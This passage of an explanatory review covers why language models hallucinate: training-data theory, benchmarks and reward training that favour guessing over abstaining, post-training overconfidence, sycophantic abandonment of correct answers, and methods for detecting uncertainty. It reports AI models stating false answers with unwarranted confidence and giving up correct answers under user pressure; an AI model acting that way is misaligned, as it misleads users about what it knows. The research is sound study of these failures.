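Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* by training models on data whose singleton rate they could control. They began with bigram models, which predict each word or name from the one before it. Each model learned from 10,000 statements, each listing a film's actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They moved the singleton rate from 0% to 100% by changing how often facts repeated, and the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. It rose only half as fast as the singleton rate, which is consistent with the bound because the bound subtracts miscalibration, and miscalibration also rose.

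They then trained four small neural language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on invented biographies. Data with fewer singletons again led to fewer hallucinations.

Miao and Kearns also deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating a small part of the training data. They trained the smallest T5 model on data with a singleton rate of about 28%, and repeated 5% of the examples ten times late in training. Hallucinations in freely generated biographies fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. With ordinary training, accuracy continued to improve slowly, but hallucination remained high.

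In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, repeating examples early in training reduced hallucinations by 8 to 10%, but repeating them late made hallucinations more common. This is possible because the theorem sets only a minimum error rate. Greater miscalibration lowers that minimum, but a miscalibrated model can still exceed it.

The experiments support the direction the theory predicts more than its exact numbers. Miao and Kearns found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the type of model and data, and they treated the inequality as a guide. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the facts they used were simple and uniform.

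### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that the bounds don't mean all language models will always hallucinate. They describe a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which answers what it can look up or compute and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. This system never hallucinates, but it fails to imitate ordinary text, so it has a large δ and the theorem doesn't apply to it. They therefore consider hallucination inevitable only for calibrated base models, and only when there are facts they can't learn. In a December 2025 talk on this work, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

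Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach the opposite conclusion by using a different definition. They imagine a table with a row for every model at every stage of its training and a column for every possible question. They then go down the diagonal, defining the correct answer to question 1 as something other than what model 1 outputs, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than what model 2 outputs, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question, and a variation on the construction makes every model wrong about infinitely many.

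The proof assumes little about the models, which only have to be computable, but a great deal about the questions. Each question has exactly one correct output, and the model must get all of them right, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination unless it is the correct output. The database system would fail this test, although few users would say it had hallucinated. The theorem shows that no model can answer every possible question correctly, which is a much weaker claim than that every model must state falsehoods.

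It also doesn't show how often the errors occur. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves a stronger version, in which every model errs on infinitely many inputs for the same set of correct answers. But infinitely many inputs can be a tiny share of what people ask. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but almost no one would see it fail.

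#### Saying something new

Das and Srivastava (2026) prove a link between innovation and hallucination that does not depend on calibration. In *Innovation*, they define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. In their setting, the data contain only true statements, so any model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates. Suppose that at most 1,000 statements are true, that a million statements are absent from the data, and that each absent statement is equally likely to be true. Each then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being true. If a model gives some probability to even one of them, there is at least a 99.9% chance that it hallucinates.

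This theorem assumes that true statements are rare, the training text has no errors, and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. It also doesn't account for prompts. Das and Srivastava tested the idea on simple word-sequence models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. They measured how often the output was new and how often human and AI judges said it couldn't be a review, and the two rates rose and fell together. But judging whether text could be a review tests its coherence more than its factual accuracy, and Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

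The assumption about unseen statements is the weakest part of the argument. It implies that a model that has never seen "17 + 38 = 55" has no more reason to output that than "17 + 38 = 56". *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine et al., 2026) points out that the assumption would also leave models almost unable to discover anything, yet leading models have recently contributed to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. Such models must be able to tell promising new statements from hopeless ones.

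Uzunoglu and colleagues therefore add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the data make plausible but don't settle. If each of these has a 20% to 50% chance of being true, a model that draws on them will produce, on average, one to four falsehoods for each discovery. The team trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and found that data with more singletons led to more correct discoveries. Removing rare facts from training data could therefore make a model discover less as well as hallucinate less. The ratio of falsehoods to discoveries applies to what a model proposes, though, and a system that checks its proposals before stating them could discard most of the false ones.

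#### Avoiding errors and covering the truth

Another group of theorems concerns whether a model can avoid errors and still produce everything that is true. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) treats the truth as an infinite set of valid strings. The learner has a list of candidate sets, one of which is correct, and sees more and more valid examples but never an invalid one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had already shown that a learner can always eventually produce only new, valid strings, but their method does this by producing an ever narrower range of them.

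Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most interesting lists of candidate sets, no model that generates text token by token can both avoid all invalid strings and cover all the valid ones it hasn't seen. We could use such a model to check which strings are valid, and so identify the correct set. Mathematicians had already proved that for these lists, no method can do this from examples of valid strings alone.

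By the theorem's standard, a model fails if it assigns any probability to even one invalid string or leaves out even one valid one, so the theorem doesn't show that a useful model must make many errors. It is also consistent with the database example, because a system that abstains on most questions avoids errors by giving up coverage.

The conflict depends on how we measure coverage. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) describes work that ranks valid strings by preference and measures the share of the higher-ranked ones that a model eventually produces. By this measure, a model can stop making errors and still cover half of the strings, which is the most this setting allows.

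Ganju and colleagues then add deadlines, so that a string counts only if the model produces it in time. For some lists of candidates, any model that eventually stops making errors covers almost none of the strings in the worst case. If the model may keep making errors at a rate that shrinks towards zero, it can again cover half of them, provided the deadlines loosen steadily for lower-ranked strings.

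These coverage results all assume that the learner is given only valid examples. Kalavasis and colleagues show that a learner also given examples labelled as invalid can eventually avoid errors and still cover everything, for any countable list of candidates. Pretraining provides no such labels, but post-training can.

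## How grading and human feedback reward guessing

Post-training can supply the labels that pretraining lacks, because human judges and automatic checks can mark false answers as false. This removes some errors. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true answers over popular sayings and misconceptions. After post-training, it did much better.

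Invented birthdays are harder to remove. Developers can't correct them one at a time, because a model that has learned Adam Kalai's birthday still doesn't know those of other obscure people. Post-training would have to teach models to abstain whenever no answer is probable. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches them to guess instead, because developers judge models by tests that reward guessing.

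### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Most of these tests use binary grading: a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

An abstention always scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score whenever p is above zero. Even a birthday picked at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Over 10,000 such questions, a model that guesses would score about 27 points, compared with 0 for a model that abstains. The other 9,973 or so guesses would be false, but they would not lower the model's score.

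Kalai and colleagues prove that under binary grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer, because at least one plausible answer must have some chance of being right. The proof also covers models that can search the web, since a guess still can't score less than "I don't know" when a search turns up nothing useful.

Binary grading can explain why a model guesses a date instead of declining to answer, but it doesn't explain very well why the model shows no doubt. A grader that checks only the date will give "perhaps 7 March" the same point as "7 March". Human feedback is a more likely cause of the confident tone.

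To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025. Eight came from two public leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". Several are multiple-choice tests without that option. SWE-bench runs tests on the model's corrected code, so admitting uncertainty gets the same failing grade as a faulty correction.

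The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. So even on WildBench, an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a reply that contains hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues chose these benchmarks for their influence, so the nine-in-ten figure isn't an estimate for all tests. HELM's wider collection includes some questions whose correct answer is that it can't be determined. AA-Omniscience, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, came out two months after the preprint.

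### Charging for wrong answers

In OpenAI's summary for general readers, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short, difficult factual questions. The first three rows below show their results. The last two show scores for the same results under different scoring rules, in points per 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
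| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with 1 point off per error | −4 | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting just 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking. Deducting a full point would put both models below one that abstained on every question. The two models differ in many ways besides their willingness to guess, so the comparison doesn't show why the newer one abstains so much more. But it does illustrate that an accuracy score captures little of this difference.

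The proposed remedy is to choose the penalty so that guessing pays only above a chosen level of confidence. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for answering is

p − k(1 − p)

This is above zero when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To set the correctness threshold at t, the grader therefore needs a penalty of

k = t/(1 − t)

With this penalty, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. The table shows the expected score at several thresholds for an answer that has an 80% chance of being right.

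| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.00 |

The model should answer in the first three cases and abstain in the last. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

Penalties like this are an old idea, used in several exams, including India's JEE entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues build on this idea by proposing that each question's instructions state the threshold, and that the penalties be added to the mainstream tests developers already compete on, such as SWE-bench. They expect another specialised hallucination test to have little effect while hundreds of others reward accuracy alone.

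Stating the threshold also lets an auditor check whether a model answers when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold and abstains otherwise. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and a model that has it would do best at every threshold. The auditor can compare right and wrong answers at different thresholds without asking the model for a percentage.

Horokh and Rizzo describe a similar experiment from Kalai's March 2026 lecture, which tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. The experimenters also built a more cautious version of each model, which ran every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. The cautious versions hallucinated less but also lost some correct answers. When the instructions offered partial credit for abstaining, all four models abstained more often, and the cautious versions scored higher than the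 originals. The cautious versions scored lower when the instructions didn't state this rule.

So current models can abstain more than they usually do. Whether they abstain on the right questions depends on how well they can detect their own uncertainty.

### What post-training does to confidence

A plot OpenAI published in 2023 showed that post-training made GPT-4 less calibrated on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. OpenAI also found that the base and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams.

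Newer models follow the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six openly available models on MMLU. Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but it raised the expected calibration error from about 0.06 to 0.19. Putting the questions in the usual chat format raised the error further, to 0.22. The error roughly doubled for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, while for Gemma 3 4B it rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

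*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on what each kind of training optimises. For some type of question, one answer might be right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, with nothing in the question to indicate which. Pretraining's cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, which is perfectly calibrated. If training instead gives 1 point for each correct answer, a model that keeps the 60/40 split earns an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question, while a model that always gives the first answer earns 0.60. Training for reward therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 100%, even though it is still right only 60% of the time.

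Nakkiran and colleagues tested this idea in more than 650 evaluations. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models of all sizes were well calibrated by this measure when they answered directly, but post-trained models were often overconfident. In one family built on Mistral-7B, the version trained only on sample conversations stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version also trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to train a model to favour the preferred one, was significantly miscalibrated.

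In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed one model through each stage of its training. They used Tülu 3, an openly documented series of models based on Llama 3.1 8B, and asked 22,267 factual questions at each stage. They counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95.

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
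|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.49% | 0.28% | 4% |
| After sample conversations | 13.25% | 1.16% | 8% |
| After preference pairs (DPO) | 21.29% | 2.79% | 12% |
| After automatic scoring | 24.62% | 3.83% | 13% |

Confident errors became more than 13 times as common. Confident correct answers also became nearly four times as common, so the last column, which roughly tripled, is a fairer measure of the damage. The results also suggest that training on sample conversations does some of the harm, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found little harm at that stage. The two teams used different models and measures of confidence, which may explain the disagreement.

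Post-training also makes it harder to expose a guess by asking again. Across the post-trained models that Huang and colleagues tested, 68% of confident errors were stable, meaning the model gave the same false answer when sampled repeatedly.

The paper's results call for some caution. It reports in one place that post-training lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42%, but in another that post-training raised accuracy on both sets of questions. The instructions also asked for only a name, so the study measured confidence in forced answers more than whether models chose to guess.

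Post-training does not simply ruin a model's confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in three ways on the same mathematics problems. They tested whether a model's confidence before it began reasoning distinguished the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't. On their measure, where 0.5 is chance, the original model scored 0.59 and the copy trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, scored 0.32. That copy tended to be more confident on the problems it failed.

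The same copy's confidence after it finished reasoning was the most useful for choosing answers. A majority vote over many of its attempts was 57.4% accurate, and counting only the most confident tenth raised accuracy to 62.8%. For the copy trained on worked solutions, the same filter lowered accuracy from 59.8% to 54.4%.

The damage also seems reversible. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that further training on example answers restored good calibration in Qwen3-4B, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning.

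### Confident and agreeable replies

Many developers collect human rankings of a sample of replies and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those rankings. They then train the assistant to score well with the reward model. If the reward model gives higher scores to replies that sound confident, the assistant will learn to sound confident whether or not its answers are right.

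Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leng and colleagues finding that reward models often have this bias. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) claims more broadly that training on human feedback rewards confident responses regardless of correctness. The evidence about reward models supports the view that this training is a cause of overconfident wording. It is weaker evidence about the human judges, because a reward model can learn a preference that the people it imitates don't share.

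The bias could arise because a judge comparing "Her birthday is 7 March" with "I'm not certain, but it may be in March" can immediately see which reply is more specific, but has to do research to find out whether the date is right. A judge with dozens of comparisons to make may not do that research.

Human feedback can also reward agreeing with the user. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues on sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its confidence to match the user's beliefs rather than its chance of being right. Suppose a model correctly gives Einstein's birthday as 14 March, and the user replies that this sounds wrong. The model can either defend the date, or apologise and offer another. A judge who shares the user's doubt or values politeness may prefer the apology. Enough judgements like this would teach a model to give up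 correct answers when challenged.

A model should be somewhat willing to reconsider when users object, because they probably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. But withdrawing right answers as readily as wrong ones is a fault, and Lloyd found that GPT-4 did this. OpenAI itself reported that GPT-4 could be "overly gullible" about obviously false statements from users.

Huang and colleagues tested a mild form of challenge by sending models a second message that asked them to review their answers carefully. A model was to repeat its answer if it was certain, and otherwise to correct it or reply "I do not know". The review made models less accurate on the questions they had first answered correctly. This fits the account of sycophancy but is not clear evidence for it. The message invited abstention and never claimed that the answer was wrong, so a model that was merely unsure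 could have produced the same result.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed models a question with a proposed answer, presented either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Models' confidence in the same answer was 16 to 27 percentage points higher on average when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. So a model can be too sure of its answer before anyone objects and still drop it afterwards. In both cases its confidence depends on the roles in the conversation, when it should depend only on the evidence for the answer.

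### Does the incentive cause the guessing?

Kalai and colleagues establish that there is an incentive to guess, but not that it is why current models guess. OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". A leaderboard score doesn't change a model's weights, so it can have an effect only if developers choose their training methods, or which version to release, with that score in mind.

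There is some indirect evidence that benchmarks scored by accuracy encourage models to guess. Google and OpenAI have published their models' results on several of the ten benchmarks, so both companies care about these scores. A direct test would start from one base model, select one assistant by accuracy and another by a score that penalises wrong answers, and compare how often the two guess. Kalai and colleagues report no such experiment.

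There is better evidence that the rewards used in training encourage guessing directly. Reinforcement learning often uses an automatic check that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess that might be right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know", even without a leaderboard. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in which "I don't know" also earned some reward. Moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

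Other parts of the training objective also affect how often a model is confidently wrong. When Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B repeatedly on the same preference pairs, the share of all questions it answered confidently but wrongly rose from 7.3% to 10.8%. When they limited how strongly training could favour one reply over another, without changing how abstentions were graded, the share was 7.0% after the same amount of training.

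The incentive account explains the differences between current models much less well. All the leading developers face the same public benchmarks, yet the hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience were 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Every model gets the same instructions on that test, so the instructions can't explain the gap. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate also changes with its reasoning setting, although the developer and its incentives are the same at every setting.

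The gap more plausibly exists because developers differ in how much they reward abstention. The SimpleQA results are consistent with this, since gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and o4-mini, from the same company, on 1%. But developers often keep training details private, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, so outsiders can't easily check. Shared benchmarks may well explain why guessing is common, but they clearly don't force any developer to accept a high rate of it.

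### When users want a guess

Another objection is that the remedy depends on a confidence threshold, but few users type "answer only if you are 90% sure", and many would rather have a best guess. Someone trying to remember the name of a film loses almost nothing if the model suggests the wrong one, so a threshold near zero is about right for them. They would find a model trained to abstain below 90% annoying.

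Kalai and colleagues accept part of this objection. They acknowledge that without a stated threshold, no model is best in general unless it is always right, because a cautious model suits some users and a bolder one suits others. They also consider it impractical to base the penalty on real-world harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the user. The example in the lecture that Horokh and Rizzo recorded is a wrong birthday, which is harmless in casual use but could cause harm in a hospital that relies on birthdays to verify a patient's treatment.

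The objection is a strong one against a single fixed penalty but a much weaker one against reducing hallucination, because a user who wants a guess doesn't need the model to present it as a fact. "It may be 7 March, but I have no reliable source for that" gives a user like the film-lover something to try and a user like the hospital clerk a reason to check. Kalai and colleagues recognise that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" leaves out hedged answers like this one. A scoring rule that gave credit for accurate hedging would serve both users better, provided the uncertainty the model expressed matched its real chance of being wrong.

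## Whether a model can tell that it does not know, and act on it

To hedge accurately, a model needs a signal of when its answer is likely to be wrong, and its replies must depend on that signal. A model can have the signal without using it in its replies. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, which was a good sign that it was guessing, but none of the replies expressed doubt.

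### Four ways to get a signal

Researchers usually rate a signal by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the signal gives a randomly chosen right answer a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. AUROC measures only ranking, so a model that reported 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would have an AUROC of 1, even though its percentages would be badly calibrated.

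One signal comes from asking the model to mark its own answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this with the open model Qwen3-14B. The model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is correct. The software doesn't wait for a written verdict. It reads the scores the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next token, subtracts the second from the first to get z, and converts z to a probability:

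P(True) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If "True" scores 2 points higher than "False", P(True) is 0.88. Such figures can be far too high, so Terven's team used 500 further questions with known answers to fit two numbers, α and β, and replaced the score gap z with αz + β. If α were 0.5 and β were −0.6, for example, the same 2-point gap would give a probability of 0.60. The correction changes the probabilities but not their ranking, so the AUROC on TriviaQA's trivia questions stayed at 0.78. On NQ-Open, which consists of real search queries, it was only 0.65.

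Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token, instead of the text it writes. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes the usual method. A researcher picks one layer and one position in the text, collects the hidden states there for many answers already marked right or wrong, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the right answers from the wrong ones. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. A probe applied at the end of the question estimates the risk of error before the model has written anything, while one applied at the end of the answer assesses the finished answer.

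Simple probes can detect hallucinations very well. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, report an AUROC of 0.952 across three models of about 7 billion parameters. The hidden states for hallucinated answers differed from the others by a roughly constant shift, so almost all of the signal lay along a single direction. When the researchers removed that direction, detection fell to chance. However, they tested paired examples under controlled conditions, which is probably easier than detecting hallucinations in whatever a model happens to write.

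Semantic entropy requires no access to hidden states. The software asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language model judges. The formula, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it, is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(group) × log P(group)

Suppose ten attempts at Kalai's birthday produce 3 July four times, 15 June three times, 1 January twice and 7 March once. The groups have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and with natural logarithms the entropy is

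0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28

Ten different dates would give 2.30. Ten answers about Einstein would give 0, even if some read "March 14" and others "14 March", because they form one group. The grouping step is fragile, however. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) points out that the groups can depend on the order in which the software compares the answers, and that mistakes about which answers are equivalent add noise. Its method lets an answer belong partly to several groups.

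The easiest signal to obtain is the model's confidence, stated as a percentage when asked. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) collected these percentages from recent frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence between 90% and 100% for almost all its answers, averaging about 98%, but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range. It was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

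*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 98% confidence scores 0.96, and one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states its true chance of being right. But two models scored better than the human tester. The confidence that small models report is much less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters report nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

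### Errors that repeat

Errors that a model makes every time are the hardest to detect. If it gives the same wrong birthday for someone in all ten attempts, the semantic entropy of its answers is 0, the same as when it gives Einstein's birthday correctly every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. For each wrong answer from four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original. Using science questions and trivia, they tested each signal separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC across the models and question sets.

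| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| The same, combined with a probe on a second model | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was among the best signals for detecting errors that varied between attempts and the worst for errors that repeated. It can do worse than chance on repeated errors because every one of them has an entropy near 0, while some right answers vary between attempts and so have higher entropy than the errors.

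*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of Llama 3 8B's hallucinations on a reading test were identical in all ten samples. Tan and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, up to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many errors that repeated, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a greater share of larger models' errors, so comparing a model's answers with each other should become a less useful check as models improve.

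The last row of the table suggests a partial remedy. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases. The researchers therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states and combined the two results. This helps with errors that only one model makes, but a myth that both models learned from the same web pages could still go undetected.

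Scores for the same signal also differ greatly between tests. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.595 for semantic entropy. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports that the best probe beat the best sampling method by at least 0.367 AUROC in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the sampling methods scored at most 0.633 every time, far below semantic entropy's score on varying errors in the table. A gap that large probably depends as much on which errors a test contains as on the methods.

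### Why the signal may not reach the reply

A probe can often identify errors from a model's hidden states, yet the confidence percentages the model reports are poorly calibrated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The researchers found one direction in the hidden states that tracked whether answers were right and another that tracked the percentage the model reported. The two directions were nearly at right angles (their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction), so the reported percentage could change with hardly any change in the accuracy signal. When the researchers read the accuracy estimate from the hidden states and shifted those states to make the reported percentage match, calibration improved in every model they tested.

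A model's wording can also misrepresent its certainty. In *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024) found only a weak relationship between how assertive GPT-4o's explanations sounded and a separate estimate of its certainty. The explanations still sounded sure when that estimate was low. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a stated confidence percentage may also be learned rhetoric, and that users may trust a precise number too much even when it is well calibrated on average.

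#### Familiar names

The signal that determines whether a model answers can also be the wrong one, such as whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model knows the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept. It reports that Claude declines to answer by default, because one group of features is active for any question and leads it to reply that it has too little information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan also activates features for familiar names, which suppress the default, so Claude answers. The unknown name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so Claude declines.

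The researchers tested this explanation by switching on the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin. Claude then quite consistently claimed that he plays chess.

The same misfire can occur naturally if Claude recognises a name but has learned nothing else about the person. Familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether a particular fact was in the training text. A model might have seen Adam Kalai's name on dozens of papers but never seen his birthday. The familiar name could then suppress the refusal and leave the model to guess a date. This would explain why a model may decline to discuss a stranger but invent details about a minor public figure. Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, so other mechanisms may contribute.

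#### The commit-abstain circuit

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (September 2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no definitive answer and questions whose supporting passage lacked the necessary information. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its highest score for a token that would begin an answer with its highest score for one that would begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Unsure". The difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

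This difference also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.811. The models therefore had information about which questions they couldn't answer, but still answered many of them.

To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which brings in information from other tokens, and to each of the layers' other processing blocks. Training adjusted the gates to favour answering answerable questions and abstaining on the rest. It also pushed all the gates open in one run and closed in another. The circuit consisted of the components whose gates did not move as pushed, typically about 5% of the total. Components that promote answering tended to be in earlier layers than those that promote abstaining, whose effect was often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

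Amplifying the abstention components by up to three times reduced false answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but increased false abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Amplifying the other group had the opposite effect. So the intervention made models abstain more often overall but did little to help them distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Even amplifying the abstention components a thousandfold didn't eliminate false answers.

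When the researchers removed the components that promote answering, the models became more likely to answer, which complicates the picture of one group pushing for answers and the other against. The difference in scores also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, so these components must carry some of the information needed to decide well when to abstain.

The two studies differ on whether refusing or answering comes first. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, refusal was the default and familiar names suppressed it. In the open models, a tendency to answer built up first and the tendency to abstain came late. Both accounts may be right, since the models and questions differed. But the circuit study excludes wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when Kalai was born, so it doesn't explain why a model invents a birthday.

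### Does a stated threshold change what a model does?

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a correctness threshold in each question, which assumes that models can follow one. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, November 2026) tests this assumption directly. To follow a threshold, a model must have abstention available as a reply, have a usable estimate of its probability of being right, and apply the threshold to that estimate. Making abstention available could be enough to increase it, even if the other two conditions are not met.

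The main experiment covered 12 checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from three post-training stages of four fully open models: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, whose subjects ranged from obscure to popular. The models were instructed to abstain if their probability of being correct was below the threshold, and were told that abstaining would earn the threshold's value as partial credit. This scoring favors the same decisions as a penalty for errors.

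On 500 of the questions, Moon varied the threshold and either included or omitted the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives average abstention rates.

| | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, although a stricter threshold should never make a model answer more.

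Individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 0.5 because it is too unsure should also decline it at 0.9. Without the line, decisions broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and on 40.1% for one checkpoint. Not all of these are clearly failures, because stating a threshold might change a model's estimate of how likely it is to be right.

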